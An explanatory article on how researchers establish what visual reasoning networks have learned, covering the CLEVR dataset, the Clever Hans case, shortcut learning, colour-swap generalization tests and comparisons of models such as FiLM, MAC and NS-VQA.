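# Single diagnostic datasets and multi-configuration analysis: how to establish what a visual reasoning network has learned

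## What would show that a network has learned an ability?

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a question about it, such as "How many cats are there?", and returns an answer, usually one word or a number. In the yes/no form, it receives a statement ("There are three cats") and judges whether the statement is true of the image. Since the mid-2010s, nearly all such systems have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Programmers do not write a rule for counting into the network, and no one can tell whether it has learned one simply by reading the weights.

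Some researchers test a model with a diagnostic dataset, which is built to reveal which abilities a model has. The best-known one for images is *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a large set of computer-drawn scenes with questions about them. Other researchers test a model on many kinds of question, under many settings of the data and the model, and draw conclusions from the pattern of results. This approach, called multi-configuration analysis, has revealed large differences between networks that looked equally good on CLEVR.

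Kuhnle (2020), in *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*, opens with a thought experiment about how to test whether an image-question system can count. Most people would gather pictures with known numbers of objects, and would probably draw some themselves to cover every number and control what else is in view. They would then ask the system "How many?" questions and look for a pattern in any errors. Kuhnle compares this with what researchers in the field actually did. They took large numbers of images from the internet, had people write questions about them, and used accuracy on the questions that began with "How many" as a measure of counting.

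### Training, testing and the score

That practice follows from the usual way of building a network. A researcher needs many items, each with an image, a question and the correct answer. The training program feeds an item to the network, compares the network's answer with the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole set. A network can learn to answer every training item correctly just by memorizing them; Kuhnle cites a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which vision networks fitted pure noise remarkably well. So researchers set some items aside before training. They use a validation split to choose settings such as the size of the network, and a test split for the final measurement. Accuracy is the share of test items the network answers correctly.

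An accuracy figure needs something to compare it with. Chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing, is 50 percent on yes/no questions. On CLEVR, it is 33.3 percent for questions about an object's shape (three possible answers) and 12.5 percent for questions about its colour (eight). A baseline is a simple or handicapped system whose score shows how much of a result is easy to achieve. For VQA, the most informative baseline is a network that receives the question but not the image. Johnson and colleagues trained one on CLEVR, and it stayed close to chance on questions about shape, size, colour and material, so the wording of those questions provided few clues to the answers. On the VQA Dataset, a 2015 collection of photographs with questions from paid online workers, a question-only baseline did surprisingly well, and the first full models barely beat it.

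Testing on held-out items suits speech or object recognition, where nobody can write down the rule and examples are the only specification. Kuhnle argues that counting is different because it has an explicit rule, which determines the right answer even for pictures unlike any in the training set. A test split that resembles the training set leaves out those pictures.

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans, a horse owned by the retired teacher Wilhelm von Osten, raised the same problem in Berlin in the early 1900s. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and appeared to add, count, read and tell the date. In September 1904, a commission that included a veterinarian, a circus manager and several schoolteachers concluded that no trickery was involved. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described what happened when he changed the conditions.

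In the arithmetic test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no person present knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the experimenters repeated each sum knowing both numbers, he got 29 of 31. In the counting test, Hans counted balls on a frame while the experimenter's back was turned. He got none of eight trials right, but all eight once the experimenter knew the number. Hans therefore depended on the questioner. In tests with large blinders, he was right in 89 percent of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6 percent of those in which he could not, which showed that he depended on sight.

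Pfungst eventually found the cue. Questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the horse reached the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told the horse to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and the horse tapped 20. This is stronger evidence than the failures with blinders, because the proposed explanation predicted a particular wrong answer and the horse gave it.

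Some of the controls failed at first. The blinders von Osten supplied were too small to block the horse's view reliably, so it was often unclear whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72 percent of these unclear trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual signs.

Johnson and colleagues chose a name pronounced "clever" in homage to the horse. Image classifiers have also relied on unintended cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that one classifier recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this case with Pfungst's. In both cases, more tests of the same kind would have produced more correct answers without revealing the cue.

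### Changing the conditions for a network

With a network, the researcher controls the experiment through the data. For example, a program might draw one to five shapes on a plain background, choosing from squares, circles and triangles in red, blue or green, and pair each image with a true or false statement. An instance type is a class of items that call for the same kind of processing. "There are three circles" belongs to a counting type, and "A square is to the left of a triangle" belongs to a spatial relations type. A data configuration is one full setting of the drawing program, including the shapes, colours, numbers and statements. A model configuration fixes the architecture (the layout of the network's parts), the training settings and the seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training items.

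Small changes in configuration can change whether a network appears to have learned an ability. *CountVideoBench* (2026) lists counting as a documented weakness of vision-language models, which are large networks pretrained on images and text. But it also reports that a benchmark of plain geometric shapes found that these models count reliably when an image contains only one type of shape.

Now suppose the researcher removes every red square from the training images but keeps red circles and blue squares. New images generated by the same process as the training images are in-distribution, while images with red squares are out-of-distribution. "Red square" is a withheld combination. A network that handles it shows systematic generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that appeared separately in training.

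An image with eight shapes is also out-of-distribution, but it tests whether the rule extends past the largest number in the training set, not whether the network can recombine familiar parts. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The model's training images held at most 49 objects, but it had learned to count up to 99 characters in text. Its accuracy on images fell to almost zero once they held 50 objects or more, a drop that an in-distribution test split would not have revealed. Missing number words cannot explain the drop, because the model still counted text perfectly at 99.

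### Four claims behind one score

Suppose a network scores 97 percent on counting questions. People have used such a figure to support at least four claims:

- The network does well on this test split.
- The network follows the intended rule.
- The network will do well on other data.
- The network's architecture can learn the rule.

Taken literally, the claim about the test split is simple arithmetic. What researchers usually want is slightly more, namely the accuracy to expect on further items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when this step is sound. For a model $f$ and $n$ test items with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, the measured error is

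$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that accuracy is $1-\hat{R}(f)$. This estimates the expected error $R(f)$, the average over all the items that the source could produce. The estimate is good if the test items played no part in building the model, if they are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. With 970 right answers out of 1,000 independent items the standard error is about half a percentage point. A synthetic dataset can meet all three conditions easily, and for this narrow claim one dataset is enough.

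The claim about the rule needs a different kind of evidence, because different rules can give the same answers on every test item. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, takes this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is both green and "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The two descriptions imply different colors only for emeralds first examined after that date. Reynolds adds that more items from the same narrow generator may not separate such rules.

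If every shape has the same size, the coloured area grows in proportion to the number of shapes, so a network that measures area will be right however many images it is tested on. Showing it two large squares next to four small ones would reveal that it isn't counting. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a set of synthetic counting images, is designed for such comparisons. Its conditions control the objects' surface area, their spacing and the extent of the region they span, all of which a network could use in place of number.

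Recent models also sometimes reach right answers through unintended rules. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment with puzzles in which the solver infers a transformation from a few example grids. Her group had OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models produce the output grid and state the rule. When the grid was correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70 percent of the time, and people did so about 90 percent of the time. These figures are only an indirect measure, because a stated rule may not be the one that produced the grid, but accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

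Controls can rule out only the explanations that someone has thought of. Mitchell recounts a 2007 study in which infants reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet up a hill. The experimenters had checked several simpler explanations. Five years later, another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top in the helping scenes, and found that the infants' choices matched the bouncing. The original study's first author disputed this with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Evidence that a network follows the intended rule is likewise open-ended, and gets stronger each time a test rules out another plausible explanation.

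Kuhnle would presume that a network lacks an ability until experiments show otherwise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating a failed test as proof of absence. It draws on the distinction in cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A child may fail a test because she misunderstands the question, and a language model may fail because of the prompt's format. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly defines a system as having a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". These views are compatible with Kuhnle's, because a failed test is consistent with the presumption but doesn't prove it. Format is a more plausible explanation for failure when a general-purpose model meets an unfamiliar prompt than when a network has been trained only to give yes/no answers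 to statements about shapes.

Which rule a network has learned and how well it will do on other data are separate questions. A network could correctly count the objects it detects and still fail on photographs because it misses half the cats. A shortcut, a rule that works on the data at hand but is not the intended one, may also work on several datasets that share the same quirk. The direct evidence that a network will do well on other data is a test on that data, and anyone claiming this has to name the data. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in image classification. When Recht and colleagues collected new images by the original procedure and ran existing models on them, the models did about 11 to 14 percent worse, although their ranking stayed the same. The old scores were therefore reliable for ranking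 the models but overstated how accurate they would be on new images.

### One trained network or many

The claim about architecture concerns learnability, which is whether an architecture learns to solve a task when trained from a given starting point on given data. Evidence for this claim comes from training networks, and is easy to confuse with evidence about an already trained network.

In one design, the researcher freezes the weights and tests the same network on many configurations. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) does this with four public vision-language models of one to eight billion weights. Each model received four sets of synthetic images with one to nine objects, and the sets differed in how much colour and shape varied. *Counting Circuits* (2026) likewise gave three existing models images of up to ten dots, polygons or realistic objects, and found that the models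 were far worse than people at counting them. Results like these show what those models learned from their training, but not whether the same architectures could learn to count dots from suitable examples.

In the other design, the researcher trains a new network for each configuration. Kuhnle's "unit tests" work this way, since each provides training and test data for one ability. If a network trained only on counting statements passes, the architecture can learn the task in that setting. This does not show that a network with the same architecture, trained on a mixture of questions, learned it too.

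In the coloured-shapes example, a network that saw at most five shapes in training fails on images with eight. The researcher trains a second network of the same architecture on images with up to ten shapes, and it succeeds on eight. The architecture can therefore learn to count to eight, even though the first network cannot do so. A report that says only "the model" leaves unclear whether it means the trained network or the architecture.

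One clean success is enough to show that a network can learn an ability, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because the cause may be too little data, poor settings or an unlucky random seed. The stacked attention network, a common weak baseline on CLEVR, improved markedly when other researchers tuned its settings. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, Henderson and colleagues found that even averages over several runs could differ substantially between two sets of seeds.

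Studies of ImageNet have used both designs. Recht and colleagues kept the trained models fixed and changed the test images. Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known learning algorithms from scratch on a different dataset, ImageNot, and found gains similar to those on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite both studies as evidence that rankings carry over, but the first tested particular trained models, while the second tested the algorithms used to train them.

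An experiment that withholds a combination of features combines the two approaches. The researcher trains a network on images without red squares, freezes the weights and then presents red squares. One run shows what one network learned. Repeating the run with new seeds shows how consistently training the architecture on that data gives the same result, and withholding other combinations of shape and colour shows whether red squares were a special case.

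## What does CLEVR test, and what did its scores show?

CLEVR, short for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning, holds 100,000 computer-drawn images and almost a million questions about them. The program that generated both kept a complete record of what each image contains and the steps that lead to each answer. Johnson and colleagues used these records to find which steps the networks of the time got wrong.

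### Scenes, programs and questions

Every object in CLEVR is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder. It is large or small, has a shiny "metal" or matte "rubber" surface, and comes in one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible kinds of object. To make an image, the generator places three to ten random objects on a flat ground. The result is a scene graph, which lists the objects' attributes and positions and the spatial relations between them (left, right, in front and behind). The graphics program Blender draws the scene, with small random shifts of the camera and lights. The generator lets no object hide another completely, and it keeps a small gap between objects' centres so that "left of" is rarely ambiguous.

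Words like "behind" depend on viewpoint and context, so Johnson and colleagues defined them geometrically. In CLEVR, one object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground.

Each question has a functional program, a sequence of elementary operations that computes the answer from the scene graph. One of the paper's own examples uses a scene with a small brown cube at the front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" has a program of seven operations:

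| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the whole scene | small brown cube, grey cylinder, large brown cube |
| Keep only cylinders | grey cylinder |
| Check that exactly one object is left | grey cylinder |
| Find everything behind it | large brown cube |
| Keep only cubes | large brown cube |
| Check that exactly one object is left | large brown cube |
| Read off its colour | brown |

The last operation in a program defines the question type. A program that ends by counting a set gives a counting question, and one that ends by checking whether two colours are equal gives an attribute comparison.

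The two checks in the middle catch ill-posed questions. If another cube stood behind the cylinder, "the cube behind the cylinder" would not pick out one object, and the generator would discard the question. It also discards degenerate questions, which contain an unnecessary reference. If the scene held only one cube, "behind the cylinder" would not be needed to identify it.

Johnson and colleagues wrote 90 question families. Each has one program with blanks for attributes and relations, plus about four English wordings, some of them rewritten by crowd workers. Most ways of filling in the blanks give ill-posed or degenerate questions, so the generator uses the scene graph to rule out bad choices early, such as asking about spheres in a scene that has none. It also discards some valid questions so that the possible answers within a family come up about equally often. Otherwise a network could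 score well by learning each family's most common answer.

This balancing was only partly successful for counting, because high counts are rare in scenes with at most ten objects. Always giving the most common answer for the question type got 35 percent of counting questions right, and the question-only network got 42 percent. On questions about whether something exists, the network scored 60 percent, against 50 for guessing, possibly because a longer description ("large red cube" instead of "red cube") is less likely to match anything.

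Researchers still use these records to build new tests. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that reruns CLEVR's counting programs on the scene graphs, confirms that each result matches the official answer, and pairs questions about the same scene. Each new question asks for a comparison, difference or sum of the two counts.

### What the first networks got wrong

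Johnson and colleagues tested six systems. Two of them, the most-common-answer rule and the question-only network, ignored the image. Three combined the question with a summary of the whole image. The sixth used stacked attention, which weights each region of the image by its apparent relevance to the question. It performed best.

Because every question came with its program, the researchers could break the results down by the kind of processing required. The attention network was good at naming an attribute of a single object. But on questions about whether two objects had the same colour, shape, size or material, all six systems scored about 50 percent, which is chance. On counting, the attention network scored 52 percent, only ten points above the network that saw no image.

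Scores also depended on the layout of the question. In a chain, each step feeds the next, as in "the cube left of the sphere behind the cylinder". In a tree, two branches run separately and then join, as in "the cube that is left of the sphere and behind the cylinder". On questions about attributes, the attention network scored 92 percent on chains with two spatial relations and 74 percent on trees with one relation in each branch. Johnson and colleagues suggested that the networks lacked a short-term memory for holding one result while computing another. They also took the failure on attribute comparisons as a sign that the attention mechanism could not attend to two objects at once.

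Tests with other model configurations did not support that last explanation. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, rebuilt the attention network with a single linear layer producing the answer, and it again scored between 50 and 56 percent on attribute comparisons. When they replaced that layer with a small multi-layer network, the score rose to about 70 percent, although accuracy at naming colours fell from 83 to 73 percent. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, tuned the settings of an attention network and trained all its parts together. Their version scored 75.4 percent on attribute comparisons, while the original scored 52.3 percent. The dataset had correctly shown where the original network failed, but design choices other than attention were at least part of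 the cause.

### Right answers without every step

Accuracy on attribute questions hardly changed with the length of the program, even though one would expect questions that require more operations to be harder. Johnson and colleagues explained this by pointing out that a network can often skip a step, or get it wrong, and still give the right answer.

In the scene with two brown cubes and a grey cylinder, a network that cannot work out "behind the cylinder" may pick the wrong cube, but it will still answer "brown". To measure how often this happens, the researchers shortened each program from the inside out and ran every shortened version on the scene graph. They relaxed the rules so that a step could return several objects or several colours. Here is what happens in the example:

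1. Without the search for a cylinder, the program finds everything that is behind something else, namely the cylinder and the large cube. Keeping only cubes leaves the large one, so the answer is still brown.
2. Without "behind" as well, it finds both cubes. Both are brown, so the answer does not change.
3. Without "cube", it finds all three objects and returns brown and grey, which is wrong.

The shortest program that still gives the right answer is therefore the one for "What color is the cube?", which takes four operations instead of seven. Johnson and colleagues call this the effective question. Every system made more errors as the effective question got longer, so longer chains of reasoning were harder after all, and the full length of a question had been a poor measure of how much reasoning the answer required.

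This example is not degenerate, because a reader needs the full phrase to know which cube is meant. It shows that a question with no superfluous wording can still be answered correctly without using every word.

The researchers also checked whether a network could answer questions about spatial relations using only absolute position. Suppose a question asks what the purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere is made of. If only one purple cube lies in the front half of the image, a network can look there and ignore the sphere. To find such questions, they altered the relation operations so that the program takes everything in the front half of the image instead of finding objects in front of the sphere. If the answer is still right, absolute position is enough.

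With those questions removed, the attention network did markedly worse on attribute questions. On counting, no system beat the question-only network, and on existence questions, none beat always giving the most common answer. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the networks relied on absolute position and had not learned what the spatial words mean. The results fit that explanation, but they are weaker evidence than Pfungst got by staying bent over to make the horse tap too many times. The remaining questions may also be harder for other reasons, such as the objects being closer together. A stricter test would use scenes in which the position rule predicts one specific wrong answer.

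### Swapping the colours

These analyses all divide up one set of test questions, but Johnson and colleagues also made two new versions of the dataset, called CLEVR-CoGenT (Compositional Generalization Test). In Condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In Condition B, the two shapes swap colours. Spheres have all eight colours in both. A network trained on Condition A therefore sees every shape and every colour, but never a red cube or a blue cylinder.

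After retraining on Condition A, the attention network named the colours of cubes and cylinders with 85 percent accuracy in Condition A and 51 percent in Condition B. Its accuracy on the colours of spheres stayed about the same, so the images in Condition B were not harder in general. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell much less, from 90 to 81 percent. A network that only named colours it had seen on that shape in training would have scored zero on the swapped objects. This one scored 51 percent, so it had only partly separated colour from shape.

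The first CLEVR paper reported more than a single score. Johnson and colleagues compared results across question types, layouts and effective lengths, removed questions that a suspected shortcut could answer, and retrained the networks on different data. They also warned that accuracy on CLEVR "is not an end goal in itself", because a system hand-programmed with knowledge of CLEVR's small world might do well on it but be useless on real images. They therefore recommended using the dataset alongside others.

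### How scores rose to 99 percent

When CLEVR came out, the attention network's overall accuracy was 68.5 percent, and people scored 92.6. Within about six months, two new models had passed the human figure. In Johnson and colleagues' 2017 model, one network translates the question into a program, and a second network assembles small modules, one for each operation, and runs them on the image. The model reached 96.9 percent when trained with the programs of all 700,000 training questions, and 95.4 percent with only 18,000 of them. The relation network of Santoro and colleagues, which used no programs, scored 95.5 percent. It compares every pair of image locations in light of the question, adds up the results and computes an answer from the sum.

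The next model, FiLM, had neither programs nor a special part for comparing objects. The name stands for feature-wise linear modulation. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, wanted to know whether a general-purpose network could learn the task from images, questions and answers alone. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional network, a standard kind of image-processing network, turns the image into 128 feature maps. Each map is a grid of 14 by 14 numbers that records how strongly some visual feature is present at each place.
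2. A second network reads the question word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers. From this list, the model computes two values for each feature map, a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$.
3. The image passes through four blocks of further processing. In each block, the model applies the scale and shift to every feature map, using new values for each block.
4. At the end, the model keeps the strongest response in each map, wherever in the image it occurs, and a small classifier picks one of 28 possible answers.

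For a question $x$ and a feature map $F_c$, the operation in the third step is

$$\text{FiLM}(F_c) = \gamma_c(x)\, F_c + \beta_c(x).$$

Suppose one map responds to redness, with values of 0.9 at a red cube, 0.5 at a brown one and 0.1 on the background. If the question leads to $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, the new values are 0.8, 0 and −0.8. The block then sets negative values to zero, so only the red cube remains. If $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both zero, the map is zero everywhere. A negative $\gamma$ reverses the map, so the places that are not red stand out.

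The same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ apply at every position in a map, so the question can directly control which features are strengthened or suppressed, but not where. The question enters the image-processing part only through this operation, so removing the operation from all four blocks leaves a network with no information about the question. That version scored 21.4 percent. The complete model scored 97.7 percent overall, 94.3 percent on counting and 99.1 percent on attribute comparisons, the question type on which all six of the first systems had scored at chance.

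Three more models closed most of the remaining gap in 2018. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* introduced MAC, which works through a question in a series of steps while keeping a running memory, and reached 98.9 percent. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, in *Transparency by Design*, reached 99.1 percent with modules that pass visible attention maps to one another. Yi, Wu and colleagues, in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, reached 99.8 percent with NS-VQA, in which one network lists the objects in the image, another translates the question into a program, and hand-written code runs the program on the list. Programmers therefore supplied much of NS-VQA's reasoning, as in the hand-built system that CLEVR's creators had warned about.

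### What people took the scores to mean

Santoro and colleagues called their result "super-human" and "a testament to the ability of our model to do relational reasoning". A review for neuroscientists, *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019), used the relation network as an example of "impressively flexible reasoning". In *CLOSURE* (2019), Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues noted that scores of 97 to 99 percent could suggest that a model can answer any question built from CLEVR's constructs, and they tested whether this was true.

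Beating the human score on CLEVR is less impressive than it sounds. That score, 92.6 percent, comes from the majority vote of three paid online workers on each of 5,500 questions. Johnson and colleagues observed in 2017 that people use words like "left" and "right" somewhat differently from CLEVR's geometric definitions, which the networks had learned from about 700,000 training questions. A network that beats the workers makes fewer mistakes on this task, but that is little evidence of how flexibly it reasons.

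Santoro and colleagues had better evidence for their claim about relations than the CLEVR score. They made a simpler dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR, which separates relational questions from the rest. A network with the relation module scored above 94 percent on both kinds. When an ordinary multi-layer network replaced the module, performance was as good on the non-relational questions but fell to 63 percent on the relational ones. The module helped in that setting, but FiLM's success soon showed that a network can do well on CLEVR without explicit pairwise comparisons.

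Perez and colleagues trained a version of FiLM whose own layers could not pass information between positions in the image until the final pooling step. It scored 95.3 percent, almost the same as the relation network, which processes relations very differently. They attributed this score to the spatial information already present at each location in the features from the pretrained image network.

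By this point, it was also hard to tell from overall accuracy which parts of a model mattered. With about 150,000 test questions, the sampling error on a score near 98 percent is about 0.04 percentage points, assuming the questions are independent. Training runs varied much more than that, and five runs of the same FiLM architecture had a standard deviation of 0.4 points on the validation set. Versions with two to twelve blocks scored between 96.7 and 97.7 percent, and a version with the scale and shift in only one of its four blocks scored 97.3. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from the effect of changing the random seed.

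When FiLM miscounted, it was off by exactly one in 96.1 percent of cases. Perez and colleagues saw this as a sign that it had learned how numbers relate, but a network that merely estimates quantities would also tend to miss by one. In one scene, FiLM correctly counted one grey object and two cyan objects, but answered both that there were equally many of each and that there were fewer grey objects than cyan ones. A system that counted both sets and compared the results would not contradict itself. Kuhnle later examined FiLM's abilities more closely by testing different kinds of statement separately.

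A model could also answer correctly using the wrong program. Johnson and colleagues' 2017 model, when trained with 9,000 example programs, answered 88.6 percent of questions correctly. Yi and colleagues found that this version recovered only about half of the programs and tended to produce long, wrong ones that happened to give the right answer. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because two different programs can be equivalent.

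### Where models with similar scores differed

Models with similar scores on CLEVR differed more when researchers changed the questions, the training data or the colours. For their 2017 paper, Johnson and colleagues collected CLEVR-Humans, a set of about 32,000 questions that online workers wrote about CLEVR images. The workers had to think of questions that would be hard for a smart robot and had answers that occur in CLEVR. Three other workers then answered each question, and the researchers removed the questions that most of these three got wrong.

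The table gives overall accuracy in percent on CLEVR, on the two colour conditions after training on Condition A alone, and on CLEVR-Humans before and after fine-tuning (extra training) on human questions. In a few rows, the scores come from slightly different versions of the same model.

| Model | CLEVR | Condition A | Condition B | Humans, before | Humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention, improved | 73.2 | 80.3 | 68.7 | 50.4 | 57.6 |
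| Program generator, 18,000 programs | 95.4 | 96.6 | 73.7 | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| FiLM | 97.7 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | – | – | 57.4 | 81.5 |
| Transparency by Design | 99.1 | 98.8 | 75.4 | – | – |
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 99.8 | 63.9 | – | 67.8 |

FiLM beat the improved attention network by more than 24 points on CLEVR, but by only about six on human questions before fine-tuning. Scores were generally lower on the human questions, partly because some contain words missing from the networks' training data. Other questions require skills that the networks don't learn from CLEVR, such as recognising a reflection or imagining the scene with all the cubes removed. After fine-tuning on about 18,000 human questions, MAC led the program generator by nearly 15 points on such questions, compared with 3.5 points on CLEVR.

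Less training data had a similar effect. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* reports that when trained on a random tenth of CLEVR's questions, MAC still reached 85.5 percent, while FiLM, the program generator and stacked attention scored between 49 and 55 percent. Always giving the most common answer for the question type gets about 42 percent, so the other three had learned rather little from this much data.

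Models with nearly perfect CLEVR scores still had trouble with the colour swap. Every model in the table with a colour-swap result lost at least 11 points, and NS-VQA, which had the highest CLEVR score, did worst in Condition B. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, concludes that later methods reduced the problem but did not remove it. Researchers still use the test to compare newer systems, and *NeSyCoCo* (2024) reports the best results on it, ahead of two earlier models.

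The networks failed in different ways. The first attention network had trouble naming the colours of swapped objects, while Mascharka and colleagues found that their model had trouble with shapes. The rate at which it correctly identified an object's shape fell from 0.90 in Condition A to 0.22 in Condition B, while the rate for colour fell only from 0.91 to 0.84. When asked to find cubes, the model missed a cyan one because all the cubes in its training images were grey, blue, brown or yellow.

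The same architectures could learn the swapped combinations from a modest number of examples. After fine-tuning on 30,000 questions from Condition B, FiLM scored 96.9 percent on that condition, but its accuracy on Condition A dropped from 98.3 to 80.8 percent. Mascharka and colleagues' model scored above 96 percent on both conditions after the same fine-tuning.

Yi and colleagues traced NS-VQA's failure to the part that recognises objects, which had learned to tell shapes by their colours. That works in Condition A, where every blue object that isn't a sphere is a cube. To test this explanation, they trained a separate shape recogniser on grey-scale images. Accuracy on Condition B rose from 63.9 to 98.4 percent without any training on that condition. *Re-Thinking Inverse Graphics With Large Language Models* (2024) later found the same weakness in a retrained NS-VQA, which was over 99 percent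 accurate on the trained colours but much worse at recognising shapes when the colours were swapped.

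## Why can a high score on one dataset mislead?

NS-VQA scored 99.8 percent on CLEVR's Condition A, but it recognised shapes partly by their colours. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of neural networks come from shortcuts like this one.

### Many rules fit the same data

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to tell the shapes apart by position rather than appearance.

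"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts the rules a network could use to tell stars from moons by which tests each rule passes. The rule "answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" fails on the training images, since moons contain white pixels too. A rule that memorizes the training images works on them but fails on a held-out split. At least three rules pass both tests: judging by shape, judging by location, and counting white pixels (the moons are smaller). Moving the shapes around defeats the location rule, and varying their size defeats the pixel count. Only the intended rule, judging by shape, still works after both changes.

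The architecture also affects which of these rules a network can learn. The network in the demonstration had separate weights for every pixel, which made location easy to use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same weights across the whole image.

A short calculation shows why the held-out split could not help. Let $P$ be the distribution that the test items come from, let $f$ and $g$ be two rules, and let $D$ be the set of items on which they give different answers. Outside $D$, the rules are right or wrong together, so their expected accuracies can differ by at most the weight that $P$ puts on $D$:

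$$\left|\text{acc}_P(f) - \text{acc}_P(g)\right| \le P(D).$$

If $P(D) = 0$, the two rules give the same answer to every test item. They therefore have the same accuracy on a test of any size, and the same value for any other score computed from their answers, including a breakdown by question type. For the shape and location rules, $D$ contains images such as a star at the top left, which the generator never produced.

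A test may also not distinguish two rules when $P(D)$ is positive but small. If the rules disagree on one item in 1,000, a test with 1,000 independent items has a 37 percent chance of containing no such items ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). If it contains one or two, the rules' scores will differ by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The remedy is to draw items from a different distribution that puts most of its weight on $D$. On yes/no questions, exactly one of the two rules is right about each item in $D$, so if $f$ is the correct rule, $g$ scores zero there. Pfungst got this kind of evidence when he made the horse tap 20 instead of 13.

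Geirhos and colleagues recommend that an out-of-distribution test have a clear shift from the training data, a well-defined intended solution, and items that are hard for most current models. Choosing hard items helps to find weaknesses, but it also makes a low score a poor estimate of how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

### A shortcut that scores 90 percent

In this invented example, the test split does contain revealing items. Each image shows one circle and one square, and the question is always "Is the circle to the left of the square?" The two shapes lie in opposite halves of the picture in 80 percent of the images and in the same half in the other 20 percent.

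Suppose a network checks only which half each shape is in. When the shapes are in opposite halves, this always gives the right answer. When they are in the same half, the network has nothing to go on and guesses, so it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

A second network compares the two positions as intended but makes a mistake on one item in ten, wherever the shapes are, so it also scores 90 percent.

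| Accuracy in percent (invented) | Opposite halves | Same half | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position shortcut | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| Intended rule with random errors | 90 | 90 | 90 |

In a test with 1,000 items, about 200 would have both shapes in the same half. The standard error of the shortcut's score on those items is about 3.5 percentage points, so 50 percent would be easy to distinguish from 90 percent. A researcher who suspects the shortcut can detect it by regrouping items already in the test, much as Johnson and colleagues set aside the CLEVR questions that absolute position could answer. If the generator had always put the shapes in opposite halves, the researcher would need new images to detect it.

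If a network uses a shortcut that correctly answers a share $s$ of yes/no items and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is $(1+s)/2$. It could therefore score 97 percent with a shortcut that works on 94 percent of the items, while guessing on the other 6 percent.

### What decides which rule a network learns

Experiments show that which cue a network learns depends both on how well the cue predicts the answer and on how easily the network can extract it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties predictivity and availability. A cue's predictivity is the share of training items on which it points to the right answer. Availability is harder to define, and researchers usually raise it by making a cue larger, stronger or simpler to compute.

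Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested whether networks rely more on an easy cue or a more predictive one. They trained small networks on strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits carried an easy cue, which a single layer of weights could read off. The other 16 carried a hard cue, which required a network to combine bits in a way that no single layer can. The hard cue matched the answer 90 percent of the time, while they varied how often the easy cue did. To measure how much a network relied on each cue, they made the other one uninformative. Even when the easy cue matched the answer only 80 percent of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the more predictive hard cue.

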